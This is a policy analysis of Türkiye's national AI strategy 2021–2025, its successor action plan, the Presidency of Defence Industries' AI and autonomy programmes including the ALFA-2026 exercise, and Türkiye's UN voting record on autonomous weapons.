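# Türkiye's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021–2025 and its defence dimension

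## The 2021 strategy: goals, institutions and results

The National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021–2025 was Türkiye's first national plan for artificial intelligence (AI). The Digital Transformation Office (DTO) and the Ministry of Industry and Technology wrote it. The DTO was part of the Turkish Presidency and coordinated digital projects, including AI projects, across public institutions. The ministry handles AI in industry. The strategy is largely civil and covers training, research funding, data and public services. Military AI falls mostly to the Presidency of Defence Industries (SSB), which runs arms procurement, directs the defence industry and makes its own plans for AI and autonomous systems.

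All three work under one policy, the National Technology Initiative (called the National Technology Move in some English texts), which aims to build critical technologies at home. The Digital Transformation Office's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021-2025* (2021) traces this policy to turmoil in the world economy, which had made domestic production a priority for both social welfare and national security. TÜBİTAK (2026), the state research council, describes the initiative's aims as technological independence and global competitiveness. The initiative covers both civil and military technology, which is one reason the line between civil and military AI policy in Türkiye is hard to draw.

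### How the strategy came about

The Eleventh Development Plan, the state's general economic programme, had listed AI among the country's critical technologies. Measure 473.1 of the Presidential Annual Programme for 2021 then required the DTO and the ministry to prepare a national AI strategy, at a time when more than 60 countries already had one.

The two bodies interviewed officials in the Presidency and 16 ministries, along with 38 private organisations, 26 universities and 103 individual experts. They also surveyed companies in technology parks and studied other countries' strategies. Only three non-governmental organisations gave interviews, and only four attended the workshops. The DTO and the ministry called the strategy exploratory because it was Türkiye's first and the technology was changing quickly, and they expected to revise it along the way.

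Presidential Circular 2021/18 put the strategy into effect. It appeared in the Official Gazette on 20 August 2021, as the law firm Moroğlu Arseven notes in *The Presidential Circular on the Türkiye Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Was Published*.

### Priorities and targets

The strategy has three levels. At the top stand six priorities:

- training AI experts and increasing employment in the field
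- supporting research, entrepreneurship and innovation
- easier access to good data and technical infrastructure
- regulation that speeds up social and economic adaptation
- international cooperation
- faster change in institutions and the workforce

These priorities are divided into 24 objectives, and the objectives into 119 measures. For example, one objective under the data priority is a system for sharing data securely. One of its four measures is a "Public Data Space", where public institutions can exchange and analyse data. The 2025 target is to have at least 50 institutions in it.

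The strategy focuses most on people and organisations. Its first priority has 25 measures and its last has 30, together nearly half the total, while international cooperation has 11. A measure is usually a single sentence of intent, such as "Foreign nationals and immigrants skilled in AI will be employed." The DTO and the ministry left the detail to action plans, which the responsible institutions were to write later.

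The targets are more specific. The table below lists the main numerical targets beside the starting points that the DTO and the ministry recorded in 2021.

| Target for 2025 | Starting point |
|---|---|
| AI contributes 5% of GDP | None given with the target |
| 50,000 people work in AI | No reliable data |
| 1,000 of them work in central and local government | No AI figure; about 10,000 IT staff in public bodies |
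| 10,000 people hold graduate-level diplomas in AI | No figure given with the target; 14 master's programmes and one doctoral programme in AI |
| 5,000 academics work in AI | 1,218 |
| 1,000 AI start-ups | 205 |
| A top-20 place in international AI indices | 67th of 172 (Oxford Insights, 2020); 41st of 54 (Tortoise Media, 2019) |

The measurable targets were ambitious. In about four years, the number of start-ups had to grow almost fivefold and the number of academics fourfold. Türkiye already ranked 16th in the world by number of AI publications, but the DTO and the ministry conceded that too little of this research led to patents and products.

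The other targets are hard to check. The GDP target came with no rule for deciding which output counts as AI's contribution. On employment, the two bodies admitted that they had no reliable count because no occupational classification for AI work existed, and added that other countries had the same difficulty. About 480,000 people worked in computing and communications jobs across the economy, so the employment target amounted to roughly a tenth of that workforce. The diploma target is ambiguous because the number of holders rises *to* 10,000 in the summary but *by* 10,000 in the chapter on the first priority.

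### Two layers of governance

To carry all this out, the DTO and the ministry designed a structure with a political layer and a technical one.

At the political level, a Steering Committee under the Vice-President was to decide which ministries would write action plans, keep those plans consistent and monitor the results. The DTO and the ministry shared the secretariat. The head of the DTO and a deputy minister of industry were to attend every meeting, while other deputy ministers and the president of the Council of Higher Education would attend when the agenda concerned them. SSB had no named seat. An advisory group from business, universities and civil society could make suggestions to the committee, and each ministry writing an action plan would have its own coordination group.

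The technical layer was split between the two founding bodies. The DTO's Big Data and AI Department was to run a "Public AI Ecosystem", which would track AI projects in central and local government, keep an inventory of experts and supply guidance. For industry, the ministry's General Directorate of National Technology was to oversee "Sectoral Co-Creation Laboratories" inside TÜBİTAK's AI institute, where companies and public bodies could pool data and build applications together. Five working groups would serve both sides and write evaluation reports for the Steering Committee. They covered infrastructure, data governance, human resources, law and ethics, and trustworthy AI.

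The design's weak point was its dependence on the DTO, which co-wrote the strategy, shared the secretariat and ran the public half of the technical layer.

### The 2024–2025 action plan

The government revised the strategy in August 2024 with a new action plan covering its last two years. In an interview for GovInsider's *As use matures, Türkiye moves to the next stage of its AI journey*, Yusuf Tancan, then head of the DTO, said the plan refined earlier planning and was not a new strategy. The office wanted to keep up with a fast-moving technology and respond to newer worries about AI ethics and safety. It dropped 22 projects that it judged to have little impact and added 26 actions, including a scheme for young talent and the development of a Turkish large language model.

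The plan's table of actions, in *Ulusal Yapay Zeka Stratejisi 2024-2025*, also names the institutions responsible for each action. Action 1.7, for instance, calls for curriculum standards for private schools that issue AI certificates, and lists the Ministry of Industry and Technology and the Ministry of National Education. Action 1.8, on AI training for public employees, lists the DTO, the Presidency's Human Resources Office and the relevant ministries. This is more specific than the 2021 document, whose measures only occasionally name a responsible institution.

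### What the strategy achieved

Tancan's interview is also the most detailed official account of progress. Of the 122 projects in the original plan, 34 were complete, 40 were on schedule and 22 had been dropped. If these categories do not overlap, 26 projects fall into none of them. A caption in the article puts the success rate at 57 per cent, without explanation. That figure matches neither the share of projects completed (28 per cent) nor the share either completed or on schedule (61 per cent).

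Completing projects does not necessarily mean meeting the strategy's targets. The completed work Tancan listed included 47 training and higher-education programmes in AI and 28 industry projects that TÜBİTAK had funded through an open call. Both plausibly help with the targets for jobs and diplomas, but Tancan gave no figures for people employed, degrees awarded or AI's share of GDP. The interview also included no updated counts of academics or start-ups, which would have been the easiest to compare because both had firm baselines.

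The index target also calls for some caution. Türkiye scored zero for "vision" in the 2020 Oxford Insights ranking, which measures how ready governments are to use AI in public services. Publishing a national strategy could be expected to raise that score by itself, so a climb in the ranking would be weak evidence that the measures had worked. The same source had placed the country 31st of 34 for responsible AI, a position that a strategy document alone seems less likely to change.

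Progress on some of the smaller targets is easier to judge. The strategy called for at least 100 AI applications to carry a "Trustworthy AI Seal", a certificate of ethical and technical quality, by 2025. In 2024 the DTO had not yet introduced the seal and could not say when it would. The target for the Public AI Ecosystem was 40 projects. Tancan reported that an open call for public-sector AI had produced five accepted proposals. If the target refers to these projects, it was far from being met. The DTO had made more progress on rules for public institutions, issuing a circular with standards for transparency, accountability and fairness.

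Tancan said that the DTO and the ministry reviewed public feedback every quarter and adjusted the performance indicators when necessary. This is a sensible way to manage an exploratory plan, but it also means that the two bodies that wrote the strategy were assessing it against indicators they could change.

Outside scrutiny adds little evidence about the strategy. Sayıştay (2025), the national court of accounts, audited the DTO for 2024, when the office had 121 staff and spent about 708 million lira. The auditors found its financial statements reliable in all material respects, but their opinion does not assess the strategy. They also noted that the office was not required to work on internal control, because the law on public financial management did not apply to it, and that it was still trying to hire an internal auditor.

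The Turkish parliament (TBMM) also examined AI through a research commission led by Fatih Dönmez. Its minutes list the DTO's acting head among the speakers at one of the commission's early meetings. At the same meeting, Istanbul deputy Yunus Emre asked the commission to study how AI would affect democracy, human rights and the rule of law. The Ministry of Industry and Technology drew on the commission's report when it wrote the next plan.

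In the 2026 circular that introduced the next plan, the government credited the strategy with significant gains, according to Moroğlu Arseven. This claim is hard to test without figures for the headline targets. The evidence suggests that the strategy produced training programmes, funded projects and some rules, but its effect on the economy remains unproven.

### The end of the Digital Transformation Office

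A presidential decree abolished the DTO on 28 March 2025, nine months before its strategy's term ended, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide. (Sayıştay's report gives the year as 2024, evidently an error.) The DTO's cybersecurity duties and assets went to the Cybersecurity Directorate, which the government had set up in January 2025. *From policy to action* (2025), by the think tank SETA, likewise says that a significant portion of the office's responsibilities passed to the new directorate.

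The AI duties took longer to reassign formally. On 24 December 2025 the President signed Decree 192, which created a General Directorate of Public Artificial Intelligence inside the Cybersecurity Directorate. Digital Policy Alert's *Turkiye* entry on the decree lists its tasks: national policies and action plans, legislation on AI in the public sector, data standards, a common data space, and coordination of AI across public institutions. These are close to the DTO's old role. The entry describes the decree as an expansion of the Cybersecurity Directorate's mandate, which suggests that the directorate had not formally held these duties before. If so, no institution was clearly responsible for the public-sector half of the strategy for most of its final year.

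A companion decree, number 191, covered industry. According to Digital Policy Alert, it added "and Artificial Intelligence" to the name of the ministry's General Directorate of National Technology and made the directorate responsible for national data-centre and cloud infrastructure. The division between public administration and industry thus continued after the DTO, but a security agency is now responsible for AI in the civil service.

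### The 2026–2030 action plan

In 2024 Tancan expected the DTO to publish the next strategy, but the task went to the Ministry of Industry and Technology. President Erdoğan unveiled the resulting action plan at a summit in Istanbul on 13 June 2026, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Türkiye launches AI Action Plan with $10B investment pledge* (2026). The Official Gazette published Circular 2026/9 on the plan on 18 August, according to Polat's *Presidential Circular on Türkiye’s Artificial Intelligence Action Plan (2026–2030)* (2026).

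The Ministry of Industry and Technology's *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı* has 16 actions, compared with 119 measures in its predecessor. The actions fall into four groups of four. The first group covers awareness, skills, data and rules, the second covers infrastructure and the use of AI, the third covers building models, companies and robots (here the ministry hopes to draw on the defence industry's experience), and the fourth covers investment, diplomacy and safety.

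The largest change is the emphasis on computing power. The 2021 strategy aimed mainly to share existing high-performance computers more widely and add capacity where needed. The new plan aims for 1 gigawatt of installed data-centre capacity and 10 billion dollars of private investment. Daily Sabah's *What to know about Türkiye's new AI action plan* describes that money as "mainly" private and meant for data centres, cloud computing and AI infrastructure. The ministry also promises researchers, start-ups and smaller firms 10 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. A fund of at least 10 billion lira is to support research, and another of 15 billion lira is to support growing companies.

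The 2021 skills target was 10,000 people with graduate-level diplomas. The new target is also 10,000, but this time for "advanced" specialists from an accelerated programme for third- and fourth-year engineering students and young working engineers. A further 100,000 professionals are to learn to apply AI in their own fields, such as health, law or farming. The ministry wants five million citizens to complete a basic AI literacy course within two years.

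The ministry's summary of main goals no longer includes a share of GDP, a total for AI employment or a place in the world rankings. The ministry does forecast more than 1 trillion lira of economic value, which will be about as hard to verify as the old GDP target. Most of the other goals are countable, in units such as gigawatts, certificates and dollars. They are easier to check than the 2021 targets, though several measure inputs to an AI economy rather than its outputs.

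Control has moved to a higher level and become more concentrated. A National AI Board under the President replaces the Vice-President's committee, with power to approve yearly plans, settle disputes between institutions and steer large investments. The ministry alone provides the board's secretariat. A programme office in the ministry will monitor the work day to day, and the Cybersecurity Directorate's new AI department will be represented there to plan and coordinate public-sector projects.

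The ministry has also promised a matrix of responsibilities for every action and a public website showing each action's budget, spending, timetable and status in green, yellow or red. Under the 2021 design, the working groups' evaluation reports went to the Steering Committee.

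## The Presidency of Defence Industries' own plans for AI and autonomy

SSB could manage without a named seat on the 2021 strategy's Steering Committee because it has its own decision-making committee, fund and strategic plan.

### Who decides and who pays

SSB answers directly to the President. A 1985 law created its predecessor, which moved under the President in 2017 and took its present name in 2018, according to SSB's yearly statement of goals and budget, *2026 Yılı Performans Programı* (2026).

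The Defence Industry Executive Committee makes the main decisions about which weapons Türkiye will develop at home or buy abroad. The President chairs it and sets its agenda. The other members are a vice-president, the ministers of finance, the interior, defence, and industry and technology, the chief of the general staff and the head of SSB. The committee works from the Strategic Target Plan for the armed forces, and from the Interior Ministry's priorities for the police, gendarmerie and coast guard. SSB then turns the decisions into contracts. In August 2024, for example, the committee approved Steel Dome, a project to join air defence systems for different altitudes into a single network (Şahbaz and Keçili, 2025, *2000 Yılı Sonrası Türk Savunma Sektörü ve Geliştirilen Stratejilerin İncelenmesi*).

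SSB gets part of its money from the Defence Industry Support Fund, a central bank account that it controls. The fund lies outside the general budget so that arms projects have a steady income. In 2026, SSB's ordinary budget provides 1.42 billion lira for its two activities for developing and supporting the industry. SSB runs about 1,400 projects, so this is roughly 1 million lira per project. That is far too little to develop weapons, so the fund presumably pays most of the cost. The budget table for these activities shows no spending from outside the budget, which makes it a poor guide to what SSB spends on AI.

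### AI in the planning documents

In its Twelfth Development Plan, for 2024–2028, the state promises to support research in AI, autonomous systems, quantum technologies and hypersonics, for military and civil use. SSB's strategic plan for the same years aims for a competitive and sustainable industry, home-grown future technologies, and greater capacity in SSB and the companies around it.

These aims are divided into 14 targets, none of which mentions AI by name. AI fits most naturally under Target 2.3, on gaining capabilities in "breakthrough" technologies, since the development plan puts AI and autonomous systems in that category. Target 1.3 calls for the defence industry and the civil sector to exchange more dual-use technology, which has both military and civil uses. Target 3.5 aims to draw skilled people into the industry. SSB does mention AI when setting out the plan's priorities, listing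 it with digital twins, big data and 6G as something that changes how organisations work.

The yearly indicators are no more specific. SSB's programme for 2026 has two, the industry's turnover and its exports, and neither measures progress in AI. The targets for 2026 are $22.5 billion in turnover and $8 billion in exports, and the forecasts for 2028 are $26 billion and $11 billion.

The Presidential Annual Programme for 2026, the government's list of work for the year, contains more concrete commitments. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish defense to focus on breakthrough tech in 2026* (2025) and Daily Sabah's *Turkish defense sector to focus on new tech in 2026* (2025) both report that the programme continues four defence research projects, in line with a road map that SSB drew up in 2020, and nine research projects using AI. Yeni Şafak's *Türkiye's 2026 defense strategy targets quantum and AI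 breakthroughs* reports that the government also wants a platform for quantum technologies, with a contract to design and produce quantum processors, and a domestic content rate of 83 per cent in the defence sector. The number of continuing projects shows that work is under way, but it is not a commitment to deliver results by a given date.

Individual branches of the industry have their own strategies under these plans. Şahbaz and Keçili's summary covers munitions, guns, air defence, aircraft and helicopters. In these branches, autonomy matters mainly in the platforms that carry the weapons. For example, Turkish companies have fitted small guided munitions to armed drones and are studying a very light torpedo that unmanned boats and aircraft could use.

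SSB also prepares technology road maps and keeps a report on a 2025 contest alongside them. The contest asked entrants to describe a future battlefield and the technologies in use there (SSB, 2026). It was open to staff of SSB, the Defence Ministry, the armed forces, TÜBİTAK, designated research universities, the National Defence University and companies with experience of SSB projects. The jury consisted of 110 experts from SSB, the armed forces and five large defence companies. Participation was fairly broad for defence planning, although the judges came from the organisations that would buy or build the results.

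### SAYZEK and "AI for Defense"

SSB's programme for AI expertise is the Defence Industry Artificial Intelligence Talent Cluster (SAYZEK). According to *Türkiye harnesses AI to power defense industry* (Sırt, 2025), SAYZEK aims to map the skills available in the sector, start joint work in key areas and bring civilian innovations into defence. It also aims to make better use of shared laboratories and infrastructure, speed up commercialisation and form groups of AI specialists.

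The clearest example of how this works is an academic thesis programme that SSB began in September 2024 with the Council of Higher Education, which oversees Turkish universities. SSB and the universities turn the needs of people who use military platforms and systems into projects for undergraduates and graduate students. The civil strategy addressed the same shortage of specialists by setting a target for the number of graduate diplomas and leaving the subjects open, whereas a student's topic in SAYZEK comes with a potential customer. The number of theses alone would not show whether those customers go on to use the work.

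In July 2025 SSB exhibited SAYZEK at the International Defence Industry Fair (IDEF) in Istanbul, under the title "AI for Defense" and the motto "futureAIready". Sırt calls "AI for Defense" a national strategy, but the article describes something closer to a programme and an exhibition. It mentions no targets, budget or deadlines and names no members of the cluster. One of the live demonstrations was of a civilian AI system that processes data in real time to give ships a better picture of their surroundings.

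Sırt also lists five leading companies. Havelsan makes command systems and software that helps commanders make decisions. Aselsan, an electronics company, works on computer vision (the automatic interpretation of images), language processing and decision-making. The drone maker Baykar develops autonomous missiles, Turkish Aerospace Industries builds AI for aircraft, and STM studies military uses of generative AI. The article is promotional in tone, so its descriptions are best read as what the companies want to be known for.

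### The ALFA exercise

ALFA-2026, Türkiye's first exercise devoted to AI, quantum technology and autonomous systems, is more informative about what SSB wants from autonomy. On 9 January 2026, SSB invited companies and institutions to take part through a request for information, with replies due by 10 February and the exercise planned for 5–9 October. SSB's *ALFA-2026 Yapay Zekâ, Kuantum ve Otonom Sistemler Tatbikatı Bilgi İstek Dokümanı* (2026) gives three purposes: to see what companies' unmanned systems can do in real field conditions, to show that systems from different makers can work together, and to give the makers a chance to test.

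| Scenario | What SSB wanted to see |
|---|---|
| Interoperability | Air, land and sea vehicles of different makes under one ground control station, which also combines their data |
| Built-up areas and enclosed spaces | Vehicles that find their way through tunnels, mines, caves or buildings without satellite navigation, and send back a map |
| Swarms | Groups of similar or mixed vehicles on a mission that the companies propose |
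| Protection of undersea infrastructure | Monitoring, defence and repair of cables, pipelines and offshore platforms |
| Quantum-secured communication | Drones that exchange encryption keys over laser links |
| Companies' own proposals | Any other scenario, preferably from a group of at least two organisations |

SSB cites the Subterranean Challenge, run by the US research agency DARPA, as a precedent for the second scenario. In that challenge, teams of robots mapped tunnels and caves. The interoperability and undersea scenarios involved NATO. SSB wanted the vehicles to use a NATO standard for controlling unmanned platforms, and it planned to send the combined picture to NATO centres in real time, alongside a NATO event in Canada that week.

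Applicants had to name the products they would bring and the scenario each was for. They also had to supply technical data and performance figures, list any changes the product would need, and specify the software and algorithms involved. SSB's list has no item specifically about how an operator would supervise or stop a system. That is a notable gap for an exercise on autonomy, though SSB may address this elsewhere.

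The terms favoured SSB. Companies paid for their own equipment, travel and development work, while SSB supplied the site, the permits and the infrastructure. SSB did not have to sign a contract with any company that replied. ALFA therefore let SSB survey the market before buying, at little cost to the state. It probably suited established companies better than start-ups, which would find the costs harder to bear.

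Haberler's *Savunma Sanayii Başkanı Görgün, ALFA 2026'da konuştu* (2026) reports that SSB's head, Haluk Görgün, spoke at the exercise on 8 October and described Turkish defence products as a large contribution to NATO's collective defence, in both quality and quantity. His remark is a political assessment and is not evidence of which of the systems worked.

### What "autonomy" covers

Turkish officials and companies use the word "autonomy" for several different functions. The ALFA scenarios are most exact about navigation. A vehicle has to combine readings from several sensors to hold its course without satellites, and map an unknown space while working out its own position on the map. The scenarios are less exact about swarming. SSB asks for vehicles that carry out a mission as a group, but does not specify the mission or how much the group decides for itself. None of the five scenarios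 that SSB defined expressly requires a machine to choose a target and attack it, although a company could have proposed a swarm mission that included this.

Sırt describes Baykar's KEMANKEŞ 1, a miniature cruise missile, as "AI-powered" and reports that it has destroyed ground targets. This does not establish what the AI contributed. The software might have steered the missile, recognised a target that a person had already chosen, or picked the target itself. Only the last of these would make the missile an autonomous weapon system in the usual sense. There is similar uncertainty about the reported use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya.

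DASAL, a drone company, took part in the armed forces' Ateş Serbest exercise near Ankara in October 2026. Its MİKON attack drones set off smoke bombs in the air and kept up a smokescreen for about 15 minutes, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *DASAL'ın insansız sistemleri Ateş Serbest 2026 Tatbikatı'nda operasyonel yeteneklerini sergiledi* (2026). The news agency based its report on a company statement that praised the drones' "autonomous capabilities". The smokescreen doesn't show that the drones were autonomous, because a drone under remote control could also produce one.

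The navy's exercise off Antalya, TURNAs-2026, was larger, with 41 systems from 17 companies, 18 ships, 11 aircraft and 1,300 personnel, according to DHA's *Antalya Körfezi'ndeki TURNAs-2026 Tatbikatı ile insansız sistemlerin gücü sergilendi* (2026). The tasks included covert reconnaissance and finding and destroying mines along the coast. In one demonstration, a first-person-view (FPV) drone destroyed an explosive unmanned boat, as described in Anadolu Ajansı's *Milli İnsansız Deniz Sistemleri Tatbikatı-2026'nın "Seçkin Gözlemci Günü" tamamlandı* (2026). The demonstration is good evidence that Türkiye can use unmanned systems in a naval exercise with invited observers watching, but weak evidence of autonomy, because a human pilot normally flies an FPV drone through its camera.

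### Links to the civil strategy

The documents setting out SSB's plans and the civil strategy show little connection to each other. SSB bases the priorities in its 2026 programme on the development plan, the government's medium-term economic programme and its own strategic plan, but not on the national AI strategy. SSB says it wrote its strategic plan in harmony with "other" high-level policy documents, which might include the AI strategy, but it does not name it there. In the foreword to the civil action plan for 2026–2030, the Ministry of Industry and Technology credits four earlier documents, none of them from SSB: the 2021 strategy, the 2024–2025 action plan, the parliamentary commission's report and a policy paper from the Presidency's science and technology council.

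The institutions behind the national strategy and SSB's plans are more closely connected than the documents suggest. The minister of industry and technology is involved in both, as a member of the committee that decides SSB's projects. The Council of Higher Education is also involved in both, as SSB's partner in the SAYZEK thesis programme. *Türk savunma sanayisinde "kuantum" dönemi* (Atar, 2026) reports that the council's head, Erol Özvar, joined university rectors at the launch of SSB's quantum programme in June 2026. Görgün argued at the launch that dependence on foreign countries for critical technology is a question of sovereignty as well as supply. The National Technology Initiative is based on the same reasoning, and SSB attributes part of its staff's success to the initiative's "spirit".

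Companies provide the most tangible connection. Havelsan sells a platform called MAIN, built around a Turkish language model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). According to Daily Sabah, it offers translation and meeting notes for public bodies, as well as tactical planning. SSB lists a system called MAIN, apparently the same one, among its own AI projects, alongside BİLGİN, a chatbot that answers its staff's questions about internal procedures. Baykar developed the open-source language model T3 AI with the T3 Foundation, and the Education Ministry is a partner in the project. These projects transfer skills from defence companies to civil uses, but they do not show that the AI strategy caused the transfers.

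There is less evidence of shared data or computing. SAYZEK aims to make better use of common laboratories, and the new civil plan promises processor time, but neither amounts to an arrangement between the civil and defence sides. Budgets are largely separate, except that SSB can buy systems for other public bodies if they transfer the money to its fund. The government's medium-term programme also encourages civil bodies to draw on defence companies when they buy advanced technology.

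### Does direct procurement explain SSB's progress?

Daily Sabah reported in May 2026 that officials working on the civil plan hoped to repeat the defence industry's technological gains. Whether they can do so depends on what produced those gains.

One explanation is that SSB is a buyer. It knows what the armed forces need, has a fund to pay for development and can sign long-term contracts, so a company that succeeds has a customer. Under the civil strategy, a company could get a research grant from TÜBİTAK but usually had no buyer for its product. Figures from Şahbaz and Keçili fit this explanation. Military spending was about 18 billion dollars in both 2003 and 2017, yet domestic production met 60 per cent of the armed forces' needs in 2016, up from 25 per cent in 2003. Şahbaz and Keçili attribute the increase to where the money went. Infantry rifles are a small example. SSB had a Turkish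 rifle developed, and the Executive Committee let selected gunmakers produce it. Firms that had made pistols and shotguns gained enough experience to move on to machine guns.

Field use may matter as much as procurement contracts. In its ALFA document, SSB credits the success of Turkish unmanned systems partly to lessons from active use, which manufacturers fed back into their designs. A civil ministry can copy the contracts more easily than this feedback from the field.

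The argument is stronger for weapons in general than for AI. Şahbaz and Keçili's figures end before the AI strategy began, and the two authors also mention other causes, including unstable neighbours, doubts about allies' help and political will. SSB's published indicators do not measure AI. It is plausible that SSB has moved faster than the civil ministries in AI, given the number of systems on show, but nobody can demonstrate this from turnover and exports.

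The opposing argument is that civil companies may learn little from defence work if it is secret and paid for by a separate fund. The ALFA rules give this argument some support. Participants may not brief outsiders about the request without SSB's written permission, and SSB keeps the replies for its own needs. SAYZEK explicitly aims to move civilian innovation into defence, so it may also draw scarce specialists away from civil work. In its strategic plan, however, SSB describes many defence skills as capable of adding value in the civil economy and makes offering them there a priority for 2024–2028. This implies that much of the potential was still unused when SSB wrote the plan.

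MAIN and T3 AI show that secrecy does not block every transfer. Both, however, are language products that companies had their own reasons to offer to civil users. A harder test would be whether technology that SSB itself paid for, such as navigation without satellites, comes to be used in Turkish mines, ports or rescue services. SSB's two indicators would record such a transfer only as a small increase in turnover.

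## Türkiye's position on rules for military AI, and its critics

Türkiye's diplomats have said more about human control of weapons than appears in the civil strategy or SSB's published plans. They support human control and the existing laws of war but have not supported a new treaty on autonomous weapons. Critics argue that existing law leaves gaps that only a treaty could close.

### The strategy's principles and weapons

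The 2021 strategy, prepared by the Digital Transformation Office and the Ministry of Industry and Technology, sets out principles for "all AI technologies" developed in Türkiye. They should respect human rights and not physically harm any human being. The strategy neither exempts weapons nor explains how the principles apply to them. It discusses lethal autonomous weapons only in a short summary of debates at the UN.

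Taken literally, the rule against physical harm would forbid almost any armed drone that uses AI. The government can hardly mean this, since SSB develops such weapons. The principles may cover only civil AI, which would fit the rest of the document, though "all" would then be an odd word to use. Or the rule may forbid only harm that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, does not permit in war. Türkiye's arguments at the UN are closer to this second reading. Under either reading, the strategy would give a weapons engineer little practical guidance.

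Military doctrine, SSB's contracts or the armed forces' internal orders may contain more detailed rules, which states often keep secret. Türkiye cited no national rule on human control in the three UN statements from 2023 to 2025 discussed below.

### Binding law and political promises

Türkiye is bound by general laws of war, but by none specific to military AI. It is a party to the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as mines and booby traps but do not deal with autonomous weapons. Türkiye's *Working Paper* (2024) for a CCW meeting states that the country fully implements the convention and the protocols it has joined.

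Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I of 1977, which contains the most detailed treaty rules on choosing targets and requires states to check whether each new weapon is lawful. The core targeting rules, including the ban on indiscriminate attacks, still bind Türkiye as customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law also requires states to review new weapons. A state would normally examine how an autonomous system chooses its targets during such a review.

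Türkiye's other commitments are political. The most specific come from NATO, whose defence ministers adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021:

- lawfulness
- responsibility and accountability
- explainability and traceability
- reliability
- governability
- reduction of bias

Of NATO's AI principles, governability comes closest to human control. It means that people can detect unintended behaviour in a system and disengage it or switch it off. The principles apply to Türkiye as a NATO member, but no court or inspector enforces them, and each ally decides how to put them into practice.

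### The record at the UN

The table lists the main entries in Türkiye's international record on military AI since 2023. None of them created a legal obligation. The vote totals show how many states voted in favour, voted against and abstained.

| Date | Occasion | Türkiye's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Autonomous weapons resolution, First Committee (164–5–8) | Abstained |
| May 2024 | Regional workshop for REAIM, a series of intergovernmental summits on responsible military AI | Hosted it in Istanbul |
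| 15 November 2024 | Working paper for the CCW | Called the CCW "the right forum" |
| 2 December 2024 | Autonomous weapons resolution, General Assembly (166–3–15) | Abstained |
| October 2025 | Statement to the First Committee | Promised "meaningful human control" |
| 1 December 2025 | Autonomous weapons resolution, General Assembly (164–6–7) | Abstained |
| 1 December 2025 | Military AI resolution, General Assembly (167–5–5) | Neither opposed it nor abstained |

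In 2023 the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the UN General Assembly, adopted the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. The meeting record (United Nations, 2023) shows that Türkiye was cautious, abstaining on all eleven paragraphs that were voted on separately, including one that only asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and write a report. Türkiye was the only NATO member that did not vote for the resolution as a whole.

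Türkiye continued to abstain in 2024 and 2025, while several allies changed their votes. In 2024 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania also abstained, according to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). In 2025 Poland abstained again and the United States voted against, as listed in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

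The UN Secretary-General's report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), came out in July. Türkiye is not among the states whose views arrived by the 25 May deadline. It may have replied later, in which case the UN would have posted the reply online. One of the civil strategy's goals for 2025 was to contribute actively to international rules on trustworthy AI, but the DTO and the ministry probably did not have weapons in mind.

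Türkiye has been more favourable towards general discussion of military AI. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), which affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of such systems. Türkiye probably voted for the 2025 version, since the United Nations does not list it among the states that opposed or abstained, and it took part in the vote on autonomous weapons at the same meeting.

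The 2025 resolution on military AI set up informal exchanges in Geneva, while the one on autonomous weapons called on CCW states to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Türkiye's votes suggest that it is comfortable with talks but wary of steps towards a treaty.

In its working paper, Türkiye described itself as an active advocate of responsible military AI and reported that its Istanbul workshop had brought together countries from south-eastern Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia. It did not say whether it had endorsed the declarations of the REAIM summits, and it did not mention the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a separate set of voluntary commitments led by the United States. An endorsement would strengthen Türkiye's political promises but would not be legally binding.

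### The government's case

Türkiye gave its fullest explanation after the 2023 vote. Its delegate, Mr Çetin, accepted the main concern of the resolution's supporters, calling autonomous weapons without meaningful human control "undesirable" and "in conflict with international humanitarian law". He added that the Geneva Conventions already prohibit weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so in his view existing law would be enough to address concerns about how states use autonomous weapons.

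Çetin feared that the General Assembly would create "a parallel and competing process" to the CCW, which brings together military, technical and diplomatic experts. Many states that voted for the resolution, including Australia, Japan and the United States, also wanted the CCW to stay at the centre of the discussion.

Çetin also objected that states had debated for years without agreeing on what a lethal autonomous weapon is, and that the resolution used other terms alongside the agreed one. He argued that a binding text without a definition "would not serve its intended purpose and might be open to abuse". He did not want new rules to restrict access to the underlying technologies, such as sensors, robotics and computer vision, because they also have civil uses. He thus treated civil and military AI as closely connected, although Türkiye plans them in largely separate documents.

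Türkiye proposed a gradual approach instead. States would first agree on a working definition, then prioritise a code of conduct and confidence-building measures, based on 11 guiding principles that CCW states had adopted in 2019.

By October 2025 the government had made its commitment to human control more explicit. In a statement to the First Committee, Türkiye promised that ethical safeguards, meaningful human control and compliance with international law would guide all AI-related developments, "including in the military domain". The civil strategy has no such clause about the military. The statement did not define meaningful control or specify who in Türkiye would check for it.

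Türkiye's abstention that year is harder to explain than the one in 2023. The new resolution supported the CCW's work, so there was less reason to fear a competing process, although the text also encouraged states to hold further exchanges. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists no separate Turkish explanation. The most likely reasons are the missing definition and the reference to future negotiations.

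### Does a treaty need a definition first?

Supporters of a treaty answer that states can settle the definition while they negotiate. According to the United Nations, several governments told the Secretary-General that they did not need an exact definition to begin negotiating. Some already used a working definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross, under which an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without human intervention.

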